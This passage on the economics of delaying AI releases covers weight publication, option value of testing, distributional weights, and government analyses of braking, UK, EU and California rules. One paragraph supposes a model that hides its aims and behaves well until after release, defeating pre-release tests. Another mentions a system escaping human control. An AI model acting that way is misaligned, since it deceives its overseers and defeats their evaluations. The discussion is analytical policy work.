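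Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release, since nobody can recall the copies. If a developer can learn nothing before publishing, the rule of Guerreiro and colleagues reduces to allowing or forbidding publication. A developer can often learn something first by offering the model through its own servers and publishing the weights later. But users of a hosted model can't remove its safeguards or retrain it, so testers would have to do both to find out what the published version might do.

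An assistant built into offices and schools lies between these cases. The company can turn it off quickly, but its users may have lost skills, dismissed staff or rebuilt their work around it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, where teachers may be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students. Many of these harms appear only through use, which supports Gans's argument, but the assistant gets harder to withdraw as more people depend on it, which supports a gradual release. A government could start with a few school districts and keep the old teaching methods elsewhere, so that it can compare the results and return to those methods if necessary.

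This approach does not work for a system that might escape human control. Gans, like Guerreiro and colleagues, assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so that a small trial does little damage. If a harmful system did the full $40 billion of damage a year however few people used it, the 5 per cent release would lose $7.4 billion instead of gaining $7.8 billion. If the system could cause extinction, the first clear evidence from use might be the catastrophe itself. A developer then has to learn from tests that keep the system contained, or from weaker systems.

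### What a test has to reveal

Waiting for a test has option value only if the result could change the decision and arrives before the irreversible step. How good the test has to be depends on what is at stake. Let s be the chance that a harmful system fails the test and f the chance that a safe one fails. If μ is the chance of harm and the company releases only a system that passes, waiting in the two-year example is worth

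(1 − μ) × (1 − f) × b − μ × (1 − s) × (d − b)

With the original 20 per cent chance of harm, this is 2 + 6s − 8f, in billions of dollars. An irreversible release now is worth $4 billion. For waiting to be worth more, the test must catch more than a third of harmful systems if safe ones always pass, or at least 47 per cent if a tenth of safe ones fail. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the company shouldn't release an untested system, and the required detection rate falls to 22 per cent if safe systems always pass.

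Much weaker tests can justify the 90-day delay for the earlier model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that would lead to extinction, because the possible loss is so much larger. If the company would shelve the model after a failed test, the delay is worthwhile when testing would catch at least 3 per cent of such flaws. If a tenth of safe models also failed, and each false alarm cost a year of benefits ($400 billion), testing would have to catch about 4 per cent. These figures assume that rivals don't release something equally dangerous in the meantime.

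Even 3 per cent is hard to establish. A test designed only to measure help with cyberattacks may have no chance of detecting a model that hides its aims, and 90 days of testing without a problem are no evidence of safety if the model would behave well until after its release. Nobody has a collection of deadly models to use for measuring the detection rate. A company could plant harmless faults in a model and count how many its testers find, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

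## Working out who gains and who bears the risk

A benefit-cost total can look acceptable even though most people lose. Suppose releasing a frontier model 90 days earlier brings Americans $100 billion of benefits and adds a 1 in 34,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. At $10 million per expected death, the benefits and costs are equal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' March 2026 survey put the number of American AI users at 115 million. If only they benefit, each gains about $870 and bears a risk worth $294. The other 225 million Americans bear the same risk without benefiting, so the release in effect moves $66 billion from non-users to users.

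Some non-users would gain indirectly, for instance because their hospital uses the model. But nobody pays them for the risk.

Lost wages cancel out of the total even more easily, because the employer saves what the employee loses. Something similar happened when the Trump administration proposed restricting food stamp eligibility in 2019. The think tank Equitable Growth (2023) complained that the official analysis showed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government.

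### Counting a dollar more for poorer people

Distributional weights are multipliers that count a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed agencies to use

weight = (income / median income)^(−η)

where η is the curvature of utility, γ, applied to income. The Circular set η at 1.4, so a dollar counts about 2.6 times for someone on half the median income and about 0.4 times for someone on twice the median. If the median household has $75,000, a dollar counts as $4.66 for a household on $25,000 and as less than 3 cents for one on $1 million.

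Suppose a company can release an AI system now or in 90 days, and a successor will replace it in 30 months. Its owners and heavy users have twice the median income and would gain $20 billion from an immediate release, including the wages that firms save, or a tenth less if they had to wait. Workers on half the median income would lose $2 billion in wages, or half that if they had 90 days to look for other work. People on the median income who never use the system would lose $1 billion to cyberattacks, or half that with better safeguards.

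| Group | Weight | Release now | Release in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and heavy users | 0.38 | +$20.0bn | +$18.0bn |
| Displaced workers | 2.64 | −$2.0bn | −$1.0bn |
| Non-users | 1.00 | −$1.0bn | −$0.5bn |
| Unweighted total | | $17.0bn | $16.5bn |
| Weighted total | | $1.3bn | $3.7bn |

Releasing now is better than waiting if the analysis uses no distributional weights, but waiting is better once η is above about 0.25. Using 1 or 1.4 for η would therefore give the same ranking here.

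Weights can also count against a delay. Suppose a delay deprives people on half the median income of cheap medical advice worth $1 billion to them, and saves people on twice the median income $2 billion in damage. The delay passes an unweighted test but fails a weighted one.

### The objections, and the end of the official weights

In the table, the owners could give the other two groups $1.5 billion after an immediate release, which would leave those groups as well off as under the delay and the owners $0.5 billion better off. Many economists therefore favor choosing the option with the largest unweighted total and redistributing through taxes. The law professor Daniel Hemel, in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, adds that a president who wants more redistribution has better tools than regulatory analysis, including tax enforcement. As with the compensation test,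 the $1.5 billion helps the other two groups only if they actually receive it.

A more technical objection is that redistribution weakens the incentive to earn. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, notes that the 2023 Circular counted the gain from moving money to poorer people but not this loss, which he proposes estimating with a method from tax economics. Suppose a rule favours poorer people enough to act like a 0.1-point rise in a 30 per cent tax rate. People then keep 69.9 cents of an extra dollar instead of 70, which is 0.14 per cent less. If each 1 per cent fall in what people keep reduces taxable income by 0.3 per cent, then $15 trillion of income shrinks by $6.4 billion and the government loses $1.9 billion in tax. Under Hemel's proposal, the analyst would subtract that $1.9 billion from the rule's benefits.

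The correction isn't always needed. Hemel gives the example of a rule requiring more legroom on planes, which would favour tall people, who earn more on average. Earning more doesn't make anyone taller, so the rule wouldn't affect the incentive to earn. The same is true of an AI system that mainly helps the old.

The economist Kenkel objects that weights require agencies to make value judgments for which they have no special expertise. He imagines a choice between a $100 billion gain for the richest fifth of the population and a $25 billion gain for the poorest fifth. If the richest fifth has three times the median income and the poorest fifth has a third of it, the 2023 weights turn these gains into about $21 billion and $116 billion. Kenkel would show officials the unweighted figures and let them decide. But counting every dollar equally is also a value judgment. Liscow and Sunstein defend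 OMB's adoption of the same weights for federal spending in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

The formula also produces extreme weights at very low incomes. A dollar for a household with a recorded income of $75 a year would count as almost $16,000, even if the household is a retired couple living on savings. Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, call this the "dictator paradox", because a few very poor households can decide the result. When they applied weights to a proposed limit on fine particles, the poorest 0.01 per cent of households accounted for 66 per cent of the net benefits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has dealt with this by treating everyone below the 5th percentile as if they had the income at that percentile. This makes the results more stable but ignores differences among the poorest 5 per cent.

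Febrizio and colleagues record that all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights in a joint letter, but that OMB kept them in the final version. The weights were always optional, and they lost their official status when the 2003 Circular returned in February 2025. The 2003 Circular asks agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses. An agency following it would report $17.0 billion and $16.5 billion for the two options in the table, and officials would have to decide for themselves how much the displaced workers' losses matter.

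### Weighted money and equal lives

Weights are harder to apply when lives are at stake, because agencies use a single VSL although poorer people would pay less for safety. In one of Hemel's examples, a car safety feature costs each buyer $9 and saves one life per million cars. At a VSL of $10 million, it is worth $10 per car. But if the VSL rises in proportion to income, a buyer on half the median income would pay $5 for it, and one on twice the median would pay $20. The table shows the net benefit to each of these two buyers. For simplicity, η is 1, which gives weights of 2 and 0.5.

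| Method | Buyer on half the median | Buyer on twice the median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same VSL, no weights | +$1.00 | +$1.00 | +$2.00 |
| VSL by income, no weights | −$4.00 | +$11.00 | +$7.00 |
| VSL by income, with weights | −$8.00 | +$5.50 | −$2.50 |
| Same VSL, with weights | +$2.00 | +$0.50 | +$2.50 |

The last row is inconsistent because it shows the poorer buyer gaining most, although that buyer would rather have kept the $9. Hemel found the same problem in a real 2014 rule that required rear cameras in new cars. When he used one VSL for everyone, the rule appeared to help poorer people at the expense of richer ones. When he let the VSL vary with income as the Department of Transportation's own guidance implies, the result reversed.

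Hemel admits that the method in the first row, which agencies use now, has a shaky theoretical basis, but he would keep it for practical reasons. If VSLs followed willingness to pay, those of the richest 1 per cent would be 9 to 18 times everyone else's, and publishing such figures would suggest to other people that their lives matter less.

In 2023, OMB tried another solution, telling agencies to weight money but not lives. It assumed that the VSL rises by 1.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, so a poorer person's lower VSL and higher weight would cancel exactly. But most wage studies find a rise of less than 1 per cent. If the rise is 0.6 per cent, someone on half the median income has a VSL of $6.6 million before weighting and $17.4 million after.

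Farrow (2021), in *When All Lives Matter Equally*, starts from the single VSL instead. If people's own VSLs rise with income and the government uses one figure for everyone, it has already chosen a set of weights. An analyst can apply the same weights to money by setting η equal to the percentage rise in the VSL for each 1% rise in income. With η at 0.6, a dollar counts as $1.50 for someone with half the median income and $0.66 for someone with twice the median. This seems the best of the fixes, since it treats money and lives consistently and avoids the most extreme weights.

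The car example also assumes that the people protected pay the whole cost. Hahn and Muller show that a poorer group may prefer the average VSL if it bears only a small share of the cost. The poorer buyer in the example gains from the feature if someone else pays at least $4 of the $9. In an AI delay, people give up benefits, so the analyst needs to know whose benefits are late. With every life valued equally and η at 1.4, the 90-day delay has to remove a risk of only 1 in 90,000 if its $100 billion cost falls on people with twice the median income, but 1 in 13,000 if it falls on people with half the median.

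### Who should want an earlier launch

People also differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. If a launch would end nearly all death from disease and old age, an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent yearly chance of dying gains from a 90-day delay only if it removes at least a 1-in-80 risk of being killed by the launch. For a 30-year-old with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of dying, removing a 1-in-4,000 risk is enough.

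Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations, which alone might favour waiting.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. If the worst off are people with few years left, the old get priority and the best delay is shorter, whereas counting the years people have already lived gives priority to the young and favours waiting. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans. By this measure, people of about 80 are worst off in rich countries, because the young can expect decades of medical progress, so it also favours a shorter delay.

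He also considers the view that a life is full at about 70 and that further years add little. If so, the best delay would be significantly longer, because the old would have little to gain and the young much to lose. He rejects the view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This result is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whose claim is stronger when the young face the same risk.

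Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income. In his first model, with γ at 2 and growth of 10 per cent a year, the highest yearly extinction risk worth accepting for someone whose consumption is c times the average is

10% / (7c − 1)

This is 4 per cent for someone with half the average consumption, 1.7 per cent for the average person and 0.8 per cent for someone with twice the average. With log utility the figures are much closer, at 1.9 per cent for the poorer person and 1.5 per cent for the richer one.

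### If the gains come late or never

Both arguments assume that poorer people receive their share of the gains. In Jones's model, if growth is 10 per cent a year for the average person but below about 4.2 per cent for someone with half the average consumption, the poorer person should accept *less* risk than the average person.

A worker who loses a job to AI may gain nothing. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their firms shrank had lasting earnings losses of about 25 per cent. AI may affect workers differently, but someone who expects a loss like that has no financial reason to accept any extra risk of extinction.

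Access to AI was uneven in 2026. Only selected partners had Claude Mythos Preview, and foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's best models in June. Even among American users, the gains were concentrated, with the roughly 12 per cent who refused $500 in the March survey accounting for almost half of the measured value. Some of them may have been richer and needed a larger payment to make up for the same loss, in which case the dollar figures exaggerate the difference in wellbeing.

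We can adapt Bostrom's model to include late or uncertain access to life extension. The table shows the launch date that would be best for one person, assuming a 2.5 per cent death rate, a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety work that lowers the risk at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| What the person gets if the launch succeeds | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
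| Life extension at once | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
| Life extension 20 years later | 9.6 years | 19 years |
| A 1 in 10 chance of life extension | 11.7 years | 30 years |
| Nothing | Never launch | Never launch |

Late access matters a great deal at a 3 per cent discount rate but hardly at all without discounting, because even a small chance of 1,400 extra years then dominates the decision. Bostrom's paper does not cover who gets the gains, so his claim about the poor is much weaker than his claim about the old and sick in rich countries, who would probably be among the first to get new treatments. A government that wanted to justify speed by the interests of the poor would have a much better case if it first guaranteed them access.

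### Adding up wellbeing instead of dollars

The main alternative to adding dollars is a social welfare function, which adds up people's wellbeing. The law professor Matthew Adler, who sets out the approach in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019), favours a prioritarian version, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. A common form is

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−β) / (1−β)

Here uᵢ is person i's lifetime wellbeing, and β (which can't equal 1 in this formula) sets how much priority the worse off get. If β is zero, the function adds up everyone's wellbeing, as utilitarians do.

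Suppose releasing a system raises one person's wellbeing from 16 to 18 and lowers another's from 4 to 3. Total wellbeing rises by 1, so a utilitarian would release it. A prioritarian who sets β at 0.5 would not release it, because the loss to the worse-off person then slightly outweighs the gain to the other.

Income weights like those in Circular A-4 count a poor person's dollar more because it does more good. Prioritarians also give more weight to an equal amount of good when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi. A hundred dollars might help that person as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

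An analyst can apply the priority for the worse off either to each person's expected wellbeing or to how their lives actually turn out, and the choice matters when there is a risk of catastrophe. Suppose everyone has a wellbeing of 16 and faces a 1 per cent chance of ending up with 1. With β at 0.5, this risk counts as about 1.6 times as bad under the second method as under the first, because the second gives extra weight to the very bad lives that a catastrophe would produce.

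Giving priority to people with less lifetime wellbeing can also reverse Bostrom's conclusion that priority favours speed. Suppose a delay means that a patient dies at 80 instead of 85, while a catastrophe would kill a child of 10 who would otherwise have lived to 80. If all years count equally, the child's loss is 14 times the patient's. With this priority, it counts 21 times as much if β is 0.5 and each year of life adds equally to lifetime wellbeing. This form of priority therefore favours waiting when AI would add only a few years to old people's lives.

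Critics object that nobody can measure wellbeing precisely enough to compare it between people, and that no observation can establish the right value of β, which sets how much priority the worse off get. Kenkel quotes a textbook's view that there is "little hope" of general agreement on a social welfare function. An analyst can still calculate the results for several values of β. If delaying an AI system looks worthwhile at all of them, people who disagree about β can agree on the delay.

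## Checking a finished analysis against official examples

Governments have analysed several rules that affect AI, and some of these analyses contain mistakes that readers can learn to spot. None of the rules was meant to hold back a frontier model. The analysis of a US rule on car brakes is a useful standard for judging the others, because the officials who wrote it had good data on both costs and benefits.

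### A rule that is easy to analyse

In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided to require all new cars and light trucks to brake automatically when they are about to hit another vehicle or a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* puts the cost at $354 million for each year's new vehicles. That is about $23 per vehicle, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a summary by Congress's auditors.

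About 90 per cent of the light vehicles made in 2022 already had some form of automatic braking, because manufacturers had promised to install it. NHTSA included these systems in its baseline and counted only the cost of improving them, with better software for every vehicle and a second radar for 5 per cent of vehicles. The main alternative was to keep relying on the manufacturers' promise and on published safety ratings. But the promise covered only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths happen above 25 mph.

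NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries for each year's vehicles. It valued these benefits at $7.6 billion with a 3 per cent discount rate and $6.2 billion with a 7 per cent rate. After subtracting costs, the net benefit is at least $5.8 billion. NHTSA valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so, ignoring discounting, preventing 31 deaths and no injuries would cover the cost. The rule's benefits would therefore exceed its cost even if the agency had overestimated the deaths prevented by a factor of ten.

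Tail risk matters little here. Road deaths come from thousands of separate crashes, which officials have recorded for decades, so an average describes them well. The closest thing to a catastrophe would be a software fault that made many cars brake for no reason, and the rule includes tests for false activation.

In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected and that the extra time would make the systems more reliable (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary.

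The 2024 figures give a rough upper limit on the loss from this delay. If two years' worth of new vehicles lacked the improved systems, about 720 more people would die over the life of those vehicles, and the net loss would be $11.6 billion to $14.5 billion. The true loss is probably much smaller, because NHTSA expected many vehicles to meet the standard before 2029 anyway. If half of the new vehicles did, the loss would fall by half. It would fall further if Morrison is right that systems built in a hurry would work badly.

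### Britain's unpriced harms

The British government had much less information when it analysed AI regulation. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares doing nothing with three other options. Existing regulators could follow voluntary principles, they could have a legal duty to consider those principles, or a new central regulator could impose requirements like those in the EU's AI Act. The table gives ten-year totals, discounted at 3.5 per cent.

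| Option | Priced costs | Priced benefits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Voluntary principles | £203m | £36m | −£168m |
| Duty to consider principles | £387m | £36m | −£351m |
| Central regulator | £7,567m | £57m | −£7,510m |

The department preferred the legal duty, although doing nothing had the best total. The only benefit it priced was the extra demand for AI products if people trusted them more. It described the reduction in harm from AI only in words, although harm was a main reason for regulating. Among the costs, it did not price lost innovation or what consumers would lose if the law banned some systems. An analysis of a delay to a frontier model would depend mainly on the effects the department left unpriced.

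Break-even analysis makes the table more useful. The legal duty breaks even if its unpriced benefits exceed its unpriced costs by about £41 million a year, or 60p for each person in Britain. For the central regulator, the difference must be about £880 million a year, or £13 each. Most people would probably find 60p plausible. It is much harder to judge whether the central regulator would reduce harm by £13 a person, and the department expected that option to give consumers the greatest benefits.

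Part of the cost difference also comes from the department's assumption that complying with either set of principles would cost an AI company 10 per cent of what it would pay under a central regulator. If the true figure were 30 per cent, the legal duty would look considerably worse.

The summary sheets have spaces for low and high estimates, but the department filled in only its best estimates. It did test other assumptions about how many firms would take action, how many AI systems each firm has, how risky those systems are and how far regulation would increase trust. The summary lists harms including damage to health, discrimination and loss of privacy, but gives no probability for a catastrophe.

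### The EU's AI Act and its postponement

The European Commission considered five options for the AI Act in 2021: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, the same requirements plus voluntary codes for other systems, and mandatory requirements for all AI. It chose the high-risk requirements with voluntary codes.

A study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost 17 per cent of AI investment, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021). Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission used this study as its main source on costs but left out some of the cost categories. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament,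 questioned the assumption that only 10 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk. If compliance adds 17 per cent to the cost of each high-risk system, total AI spending rises by 1.7 per cent when those systems account for 10 per cent of it, and by 5.1 per cent when they account for 30 per cent.

The European Commission described the harms to people's rights in words, with examples such as hiring software that discriminates and facial recognition that discourages people from protesting. It had good reason not to count victims, because people who lose a job or a loan to a biased system usually don't know that anyone used AI, so they rarely complain, and courts often lack the statistics to detect discrimination. These harms also happen one decision at a time, so even a good estimate wouldn't help much in valuing protection against a catastrophe.

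In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) reports. It explained that technical standards were late and that some countries had not yet named their enforcement authorities. Companies that had to comply without standards would face higher costs and might have to redo the work once the standards appeared.

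This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but the published savings don't show that the wait is worthwhile. The figure in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029, covers the whole package, which also changes data and cybersecurity rules. An analysis of the postponement would need the savings from those 16 months alone and an estimate of the harm the requirements would have prevented in that time. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argues that the package has no comprehensive impact assessment and that its savings estimates are one-sided.

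### California's very large benefit

California's privacy regulator put a dollar value on the benefits of rules it completed in 2025, and the result shows that a number can be less informative than a description in words. The rules require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess privacy risks, and they let people opt out when a business uses automated systems to make important decisions about them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates ten-year costs of $4.8 billion and benefits of $282 billion.

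The $282 billion in priced benefits comes entirely from less cybercrime, which the agency credits to the audits and risk assessments. The rules on automated decisions account for $448 million of the costs and none of the priced benefits. Their unpriced benefits, such as less discrimination and more control over personal information, would have to be worth just over $1 a year to each Californian to cover that cost. That seems plausible, but the $282 billion estimate is not evidence for it.

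The cybercrime estimate comes from Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. They started with the losses that Californians report to the FBI from seven types of crime. They assumed that victims report only 20 per cent of their losses and that the rules would prevent 12.6 per cent:

yearly benefit = reported losses / 0.20 × 0.126

Projected reported losses of $2.4 billion for 2027 give a benefit of $1.5 billion. For 2036, projected reported losses of $105 billion give a benefit of $66 billion.

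Neither percentage has strong support. The 20 per cent is the share of one ransomware group's victims who went to the police. The 12.6 per cent comes from a survey in which data breaches cost more at companies that badly neglected security rules than at the average company. Those companies may differ from the average in many other ways, and the survey didn't measure what an audit would achieve.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. Behnke and colleagues divided the total growth in losses between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years. If losses rise fivefold in seven years, this method gives 57 per cent a year. But losses that grow 57 per cent a year rise 24-fold in seven years. A fivefold rise requires a compound rate of only 26 per cent. The projections must involve compounding, because they show losses rising 44-fold between 2027 and 2036, and adding the same amount each year after 2023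 could do little more than triple them over that period.

A simple plausibility check would have caught this. The agency's final version gives a benefit of $111 billion in 2037. By the same formula, Californians would otherwise lose about $880 billion to the seven crimes that year, roughly a fifth of the state's current annual output. A consultant's report published by CalChamber (2025), a business lobby, attributes the large benefits to "an arithmetical error," and the growth rate is a likely source.

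The rules could still be worthwhile. If the two percentages are right, the benefits cover the costs when reported losses average about $770 million a year, which is a third of the projection for 2027. The analysis would have been more convincing if it had been built around that break-even figure instead of $282 billion.

The final numbers also make a delay look like a gain. The California Privacy Protection Agency moved the start back a year and phased in the audits, and its estimate of ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion. The earlier total covers 2027 to 2036, and the later one covers 2028 to 2037. Replacing the $1.5 billion for 2027 with the $111 billion for 2037 adds almost $110 billion, which is more than the whole increase. Estimated benefits for 2028, however, fell from $2.2 billion in the agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) to $1.0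 billion after the delay.

Its comparison with other options has a similar fault. The table shows the ten-year totals in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*.

| Option | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Less strict rules | $7.8bn | $60bn |
| Final rules | $4.8bn | $282bn |
| Stricter rules | $19.6bn | $186bn |

Less strict rules should not cost more than the final ones, and stricter rules should not prevent less cybercrime. The $186 billion is also the agency's earlier estimate for its draft. The agency therefore seems to have updated the figures for the final rules but not for the alternatives.

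Outside review caught some of the problems. The California Department of Finance (2024) noticed that the draft's percentages implied state revenues of about $2 trillion, seven to ten times the real figure. It asked why investment would rise by almost 36 per cent and which industries would lose the projected 126,000 jobs. But it generally agreed with the method and did not mention the growth rate. The method also uses a single path of average losses and does not include a separate probability of one enormous attack.

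### What officials find easy to price

In all these cases, officials could estimate compliance costs from working hours, wages or equipment prices. They priced benefits where they had records, such as those of crashes and reported cybercrime, or market data, such as sales of AI products. They mostly described discrimination, surveillance and loss of control over personal information in words.

This doesn't always count against regulation. Britain preferred an option with a negative total, and the only benefit California priced was probably far too large. Four cases are too few to show how governments would generally treat a delay to a frontier model, but they do show that an analyst can't copy the method from an existing AI rule. The British summary and the California cybercrime estimate deal with more ordinary harms, and neither gives a probability of catastrophe for the break-even formula.

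### What force an analysis has in the United States

A weak analysis seldom stops a US rule. Dudley found in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6 per cent of the rules they send to OIRA for review, and that OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 per cent. Agencies can revise a withdrawn rule and submit it again, and they withdraw some for political reasons, so weak analysis probably stops far fewer than 6 per cent.

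Many agencies write the analysis after they have chosen the rule, and some analyses are only a few pages long. If the president wants a rule, OIRA's economists have little power to block it. They have more influence over narrow technical choices when the agency has done careful work. In an AI rule, one such choice might be between a 60-day and a 90-day waiting period.

Companies, states or campaign groups challenge almost every major rule in court. About 30 per cent of challenged rules fail, but judges usually reject them on legal or procedural grounds and seldom examine the economics closely. The main test is whether a rule is "arbitrary and capricious". In practice, an agency has to give a reason for each important choice, such as its discount rate, though other experts may dispute it.

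Courts have also accepted benefits without a dollar value. One agency issued a rule to help prevent financial crises and described its benefits only in words. The rule survived in court because the agency explained why it couldn't estimate the benefits. Sunstein has suggested that a rule of this kind could survive even if it cost $600 million. An agency could make the same argument for a rule against AI catastrophes, since both kinds of crisis are rare and hard to predict.

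Courts do not accept every analysis. When the first Trump administration weakened emission standards for cars, one of its calculations implied that making cars cheaper would reduce demand for them. Richard Revesz, a law professor who later ran OIRA, thought the analysis had so many implausible assumptions that it would probably fail in court.

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may matter more for AI than any of this. Under the earlier *Chevron* doctrine, judges usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. Now they decide for themselves what the law means. The decision doesn't directly change how courts review an economic analysis, although lawyers disagree about whether judges will become stricter there too. But an agency that used an old consumer safety law to order a 90-day delay would have to convince a judge that Congress gave it power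 over AI models in that law, even if it showed that the delay would save lives.

The White House has made it easier to remove rules than to add them. In October 2025, OIRA's acting head issued a memo that cuts the review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, or to 14 for repeals of "factually unlawful rules". Agencies also no longer have to quantify some benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the memo in effect directs OIRA to ignore evidence that deregulation is costly.

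Agencies have described benefits in words before, and freedom is hard to price. But officials may treat an unpriced benefit as large enough to outweigh any cost, just as they can easily treat health effects as zero now that EPA has stopped pricing them. Suppose an agency wants to repeal a waiting period for AI models. The waiting period costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion of expected harm, so repealing it is worthwhile only if the added freedom is worth at least $2 billion, or about $6 per American. The memo doesn't prevent an agency from publishing that break-even figure, and readers can calculate it themselves if the agency has priced everything else.

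Executive Order 12866 doesn't bind Congress, so an AI bill can become law without any benefit-cost analysis. An agency must do the analysis later, when it writes major rules under the law. The same would be true of the AI bills before Congress in late 2026, unless they set their own requirements or exempt the agency. The order's requirement would probably also apply to a new independent AI regulator, because White House review now covers such agencies.

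A law can also settle the main question before the analysis begins. Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking, so the agency's economists could influence the test speeds and the deadline but not whether there would be a rule. If Congress ordered a waiting period for frontier models, an analysis might affect only the length of the period and the exceptions to it.

### A checklist for readers

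An error in an analysis doesn't prove that the decision is wrong. Readers should correct the error, if they can, and see whether the result changes. The braking rule's benefits would still exceed its costs even if the estimate of deaths prevented were far off, but a small error could reverse the result for an AI delay that barely breaks even.

| Error | Visible sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
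| Wrong baseline | The totals include effects that would happen anyway, or cover different years for different options | The same years for every option, including what rivals would do |
| One side priced and the other not | One side has money values and the other has only adjectives | Ranges for both sides, based on the same standard of evidence |
| Risk level used in place of risk change | The analyst multiplies the whole chance of catastrophe by the loss and calls the result the benefit of waiting | The chance with the delay and the chance without it |
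| A single discount rate | There is one total, although some effects come decades later | Results at several rates and undiscounted effects for each year |
| An average hiding the tail | There is one best estimate, with no separate probability for the worst outcomes | The probability and size of the largest losses, shown separately |
| No break-even figure | The author writes that unpriced benefits "justify" the costs, without a number | How large the missing benefit, or the cut in risk, would have to be |
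| No account of who loses | There is only a national total | Gains, losses and risks by income, age, industry and country |
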